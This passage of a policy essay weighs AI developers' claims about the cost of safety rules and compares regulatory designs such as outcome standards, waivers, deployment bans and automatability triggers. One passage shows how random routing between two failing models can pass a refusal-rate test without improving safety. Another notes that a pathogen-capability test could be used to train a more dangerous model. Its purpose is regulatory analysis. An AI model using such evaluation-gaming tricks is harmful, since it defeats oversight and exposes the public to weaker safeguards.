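For duties that consist mostly of paperwork, past procedural rules are a better guide than rules about scrubbers or catalytic converters. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a 2014 report on the environmental impact statements that American agencies must write before major projects. The statements cost between $250,000 and $2 million each but took an average of 1,675 days, so a study that counted only the money would have missed most of the burden. O'Keefe and Frazier also cite a working paper that found Europe's data protection law drove about a third of the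 available apps out of Google's app store, a loss that would not appear in a company's compliance budget.

The discount should also depend on who is making the claim. A developer that expects a rule to hurt its rivals more may understate the cost, so the ratio for its claims could be below 1 and the correction would raise its figure. A small company may also be right to complain about a sum that looks trivial. On the *Scaling Laws* podcast (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), Frazier put the legal bill for updating a privacy policy at around $5,000 and a typical start-up's operating costs at $55,000 a month, so that one document would take about 9 per cent of a month's budget.

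How much to discount a developer's claim depends most on the capability threshold. At lower thresholds, the law may require safeguards that several developers already run, and their measured costs are better evidence than the costs of any pollution rule. At the highest thresholds, the law may require something nobody has built, such as protection of model weights against the most capable states. Most of the rules that turned out cheaper than forecast relied at least partly on methods companies already understood, so they are a poor basis for judging claims about an untried safeguard.

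A poor reference class calls for a wider margin of error, not a larger discount. If the engineer's estimate and the corrected claim in the first example both had a log standard deviation of 1.5, the combined median would be $28 million, almost the same as before, but the 90 per cent range would run from $5 million to $162 million. The starting probability of infeasibility should probably also be higher. If it were 50 per cent instead of 20, the same developer's objection would raise it to 61 per cent.

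Legislators often define legal thresholds by training compute, which can hide this difference. Two models above the same threshold may need very different safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the European Union presumes a systemic risk above 10^25 operations, while an American executive order set a reporting threshold at 10^26. Thresholds also become outdated as technology changes, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends ones that officials can readily update. Each update is a reason to recheck earlier claims about cost and feasibility.

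Whether to require a safeguard depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do, as well as on the probability that the safeguard is infeasible. Suppose requiring an impossible safeguard would cost $1 billion in delayed or cancelled products. If the chance of infeasibility is 28 per cent, requiring the safeguard is the better choice as long as dropping a workable one would do more than about $400 million of expected harm. At 73 per cent, the expected harm would have to exceed about $2.8 billion.

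A model that could help someone engineer a new pathogen could easily cause that much harm. O'Keefe points out that COVID-19 cost trillions of dollars. But the other mistake can also do serious harm, because a model that never reaches the public can't help doctors or find software flaws. A rule-setter can reduce the harm from both mistakes by choosing a different kind of rule.

### Rules that depend less on the answer

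American environmental law often does the opposite. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, Congress frequently tells agencies to work out which controls an industry can achieve and afford, and then set the most protective standard that is feasible. Under such a law, an agency that believes an industry's exaggeration will set a weaker standard.

Other designs make the developer's forecast less important, although each requires the rule-setter to judge something else.

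| Design | What the rule-setter no longer has to predict | What it has to judge instead |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome standard | Which method is cheapest | Whether a test measures the outcome |
| Phased deadlines | Whether developers can comply at once | How fast they can improve |
| Waivers on proof | Whether every developer can comply | Whether each applicant really tried |
| No deployment without the safeguard | When the safeguard will exist | Whether it works |
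| Start when AI can automate compliance | When compliance will be cheap | Whether the automated tool is good enough |

An outcome standard sets a result, such as refusing a given share of dangerous requests, and lets developers find the cheapest way to achieve it. ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018) lists such standards among 12 conditions that make companies more likely to respond to a rule by innovating. Others include credible enforcement and a regulator that understands the industry.

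The main objection is that developers can meet the test without achieving its purpose. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) studied rules that judge AI services only by their outputs. They proved that such a rule can exclude every non-compliant provider and admit every compliant one only if every random mixture of failing services also counts as failing and a further technical condition holds. Many sensible rules do not satisfy this.

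Suppose a law requires a service to refuse at least 80 per cent of dangerous requests about biology and 80 per cent of those about hacking. One model refuses 100 per cent of the biology requests and 70 per cent of the hacking ones. Another does the reverse. Both fail, but a developer that sends each request to one of them at random will refuse 85 per cent in both fields and pass, without improving either model. An attacker who keeps asking will soon reach the model that is weaker in the relevant field. The regulator could tighten the rule to exclude such mixtures, but the tighter rule would also reject an honest developer whose single model refuses 85 per cent in both.

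Tests are also limited in size, so they can miss rare failures. A safeguard that fails in 1 per cent of attempts, on average, has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 attempts without a failure.

Phased deadlines start with what developers can do now and add harder duties later, which gives companies time to find cheaper methods, as they did with CFCs. The European Union's AI Act works this way. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, companies whose image, audio or text generators were on the market before August 2026 had to meet the Act's rules on marking synthetic content from 2 December 2026. The main high-risk duties start a year or more after that.

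However, companies may expect a deadline to move. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the recent changes to the Act "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels has only bought itself more time. Companies hoping for further changes would have a reason to put off expensive preparation.

Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, modelled companies that know a regulator can revise a standard after announcing it and seeing how they respond. The companies decide how much to spend on finding cheaper ways to comply. If they find one, the regulator has reason to tighten the standard, so they spend less on looking. A company with no competitors has the strongest reason to do this.

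Competition can change that, because a strict standard may hurt a company's rivals more. Puller gives the example of Whirlpool, which invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher efficiency rules. In his model, when an industry has only a few companies, a regulator that is free to revise the standard can get more innovation than one that is not. Frontier AI has only a few developers, so the result may apply there, but the model assumes that everyone knows what compliance costs, which is in dispute.

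### Waivers and the reward for not trying

A waiver lets the regulator keep a rule for all developers while giving more time to any that can prove they need it, as Congress allowed for carmakers in the 1970s. Under the current American renewable fuel programme, according to the magazine Resources, a small refinery can get a temporary exemption if it shows that complying would cause it "disproportionate economic hardship".

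According to Resources, exemptions help most when one rigid limit applies to very different companies, or when technology is improving and a company needs relief only until it catches up. Both conditions are common in AI. But a regulator that is too close to an industry can use exemptions as favours, and many laws that allow exemptions do not require an analysis of whether they benefit the public.

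Waivers can also reward companies for not trying to comply. *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* explains that many rules work only if companies first invest in cheaper ways to comply. A company that refuses to invest can leave the regulator with no sensible choice but to abandon the rule.

Suppose a safeguard would be worth $60 million a year to the public. It would cost a developer $100 million a year with existing methods, but $30 million of research would reduce that to $10 million a year. If the developer does the research, the regulator will enforce the rule, and the developer will pay $40 million in the first year. If the developer skips the research, it can truthfully report a cost of $100 million a year, which exceeds the benefit, so the regulator will grant a waiver and the developer will pay nothing.

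*Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* finds that tradable permits can solve this problem but that a tax on emissions may not. AI safeguards have no obvious equivalent of a permit, so a regulator would have to make waivers less attractive in other ways, such as requiring proof of serious research or charging at least $40 million. Setting that charge would require estimating compliance costs, which would revive part of the original dispute.

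The regulator could also refuse waivers once any competitor has met the standard. A developer that did no research would then be gambling that no rival would do any either. Carnegie Mellon University's *Considering How Many Firms Can Meet Pollutant Standards Can Spur Green Tech* (2020) offers some support for this. It describes a model in which a stricter standard becomes more likely as more companies become able to meet it, and shows that this can encourage them to develop cleaner technology.

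If only one developer can comply, however, enforcing the standard may leave that developer without competitors. Puller reports that in 1998 the US Department of Energy worried that requiring every manufacturer to match the most efficient refrigerator could cause antitrust problems. The same problem could arise with a safeguard that only one AI company knows how to build.

### No safeguard, no release

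A stricter design forbids a developer from deploying a model above the threshold until it has a working safeguard. The regulator does not need to predict when the safeguard will be ready. Under this rule, a developer's claim that the safeguard is impossible is a reason to keep the model off the market rather than to grant an exemption.

If the developer is right, though, the rule becomes a ban of unknown length. The public loses whatever good the model would have done, and rivals in other countries may release similar models anyway. The rule also gives the developer a strong reason to exaggerate how well its safeguard works, so the regulator has to be able to test the safeguard.

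A ban on release would also not cover models that a company uses only in-house. According to Kwon and Casper, a regulator needs to know such a model's training compute, its capabilities and how the company uses it to show that a law applies, but often cannot demand that information until it has shown that the law applies. California's law does not require developers to register, so officials have to identify them by other means.

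A less drastic version would limit who can use the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* observes that existing frameworks and laws cover what developers must do as capability rises in much more detail than who may obtain that capability. It proposes using the same evaluations to assign users to tiers of access. A developer whose filter is not good enough for the general public could still serve vetted hospitals or laboratories. Someone would have to do the vetting, and an approved user could still misuse the model or have an account stolen.

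### Starting a duty when AI can do the work

In a proposal published by the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that legislators pass some laws now but delay their effect until AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. They call this mechanism an automatability trigger.

One example is a law that would penalise people who export the weights of certain dangerous models without permission. It would cover a model trained with more than $10 million of computing if, compared with using the internet alone, the model made an untrained person 50 per cent more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halved the cost. Human experts currently have to do much of this testing, which is manageable for a large company but may be prohibitive for a small one.

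The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test existed. The test would have to be wrong no more than 1 per cent of the time in either direction, cost no more than $10,000 per model, be available to every company on fair terms, and produce a summary that people could check. O'Keefe and Frazier give all these figures as illustrations.

A regulator can check the price of a tool on sale much more easily than a developer's forecast. But when dangerous models are rare, even a test with a 1 per cent error rate can produce a large share of false alarms. If ten of every 1,000 models tested were dangerous, the test would catch about ten and wrongly flag about ten others, so about half of its alarms would be false. O'Keefe and Frazier also point out that someone could use the test to train a model to be better at engineering pathogens.

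The proposal is meant as a trade between people who want regulation soon and people who fear it will come too early. According to LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, the first group agrees to wait, and the second commits to accepting rules later. A fixed date could do the same, but neither side knows how fast AI will advance, so each fears the date will be wrong.

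The most serious objection is that AI may develop dangerous abilities before it can automate compliance. LawAI replies that an AI too weak to automate compliance is probably less dangerous, at least where the risk grows with general ability, but accepts that some risks may come first. The increase in cyberattacks that Alfano and colleagues described in October 2026 suggests that some already have.

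LawAI also admits that nothing in its sample text would force the Secretary of Commerce to make the finding, so an administration that disliked the law could avoid ever making it. Developers would also have little reason to build a tool that triggers their own duties, as Rozenshtein told O'Keefe and Frazier. O'Keefe expects start-ups to build the tool on top of existing models, and notes that an agreement among developers to withhold it would probably break antitrust law.

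Rozenshtein also asked why legislators shouldn't set a date and leave companies to work out how to comply, as regulators have done with car emissions. Frazier accepted that the trigger puts "a thumb on the scale" in favour of delay. He suggested adding a fallback date, perhaps 18 months or three years away, when the law would take effect even without the tool.

The European Union has already considered a similar combination. The European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties until a set period after it confirmed that technical standards or guidelines were ready. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that this period would have been six months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for AI in regulated products, and that the duties would have started by December 2027 and August 2028 respectively at the latest. If the Commission had confirmed readiness in March 2027, the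 duties for stand-alone systems would have begun that September.

The European Parliament and the member states rejected the Commission's plan and made its latest start dates the only ones. A spokesperson for the Parliament told Out-Law, a legal news service, that they hoped fixed dates would be clearer and more predictable. This mattered to companies, because under the Commission's plan they might have had only six months' notice. But the duties now cannot start early, even if the standards are ready.

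How much a trigger could save depends on how much of the compliance work AI can do. The legal scholar Paul Ohm argues in the Network Law Review that most of the AI Act's duties are office work that language models can automate. Marino and Lane go further, arguing that companies can realistically comply only by using algorithms, though they add that researchers have not yet worked out how those algorithms should work. O'Keefe and Frazier expect more of the cost to remain than Ohm does. AI cannot guard a data centre's doors, replace a test that the law says humans must perform, or shorten a compulsory six-month wait before a company publishes a model's weights.

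A trigger with a fallback date therefore suits reports and routine tests, where developers mainly complain about expense. It would do little to settle a claim that nobody can protect a model's weights from a foreign intelligence service, because a cheap tool for documenting a company's security does not improve that security.
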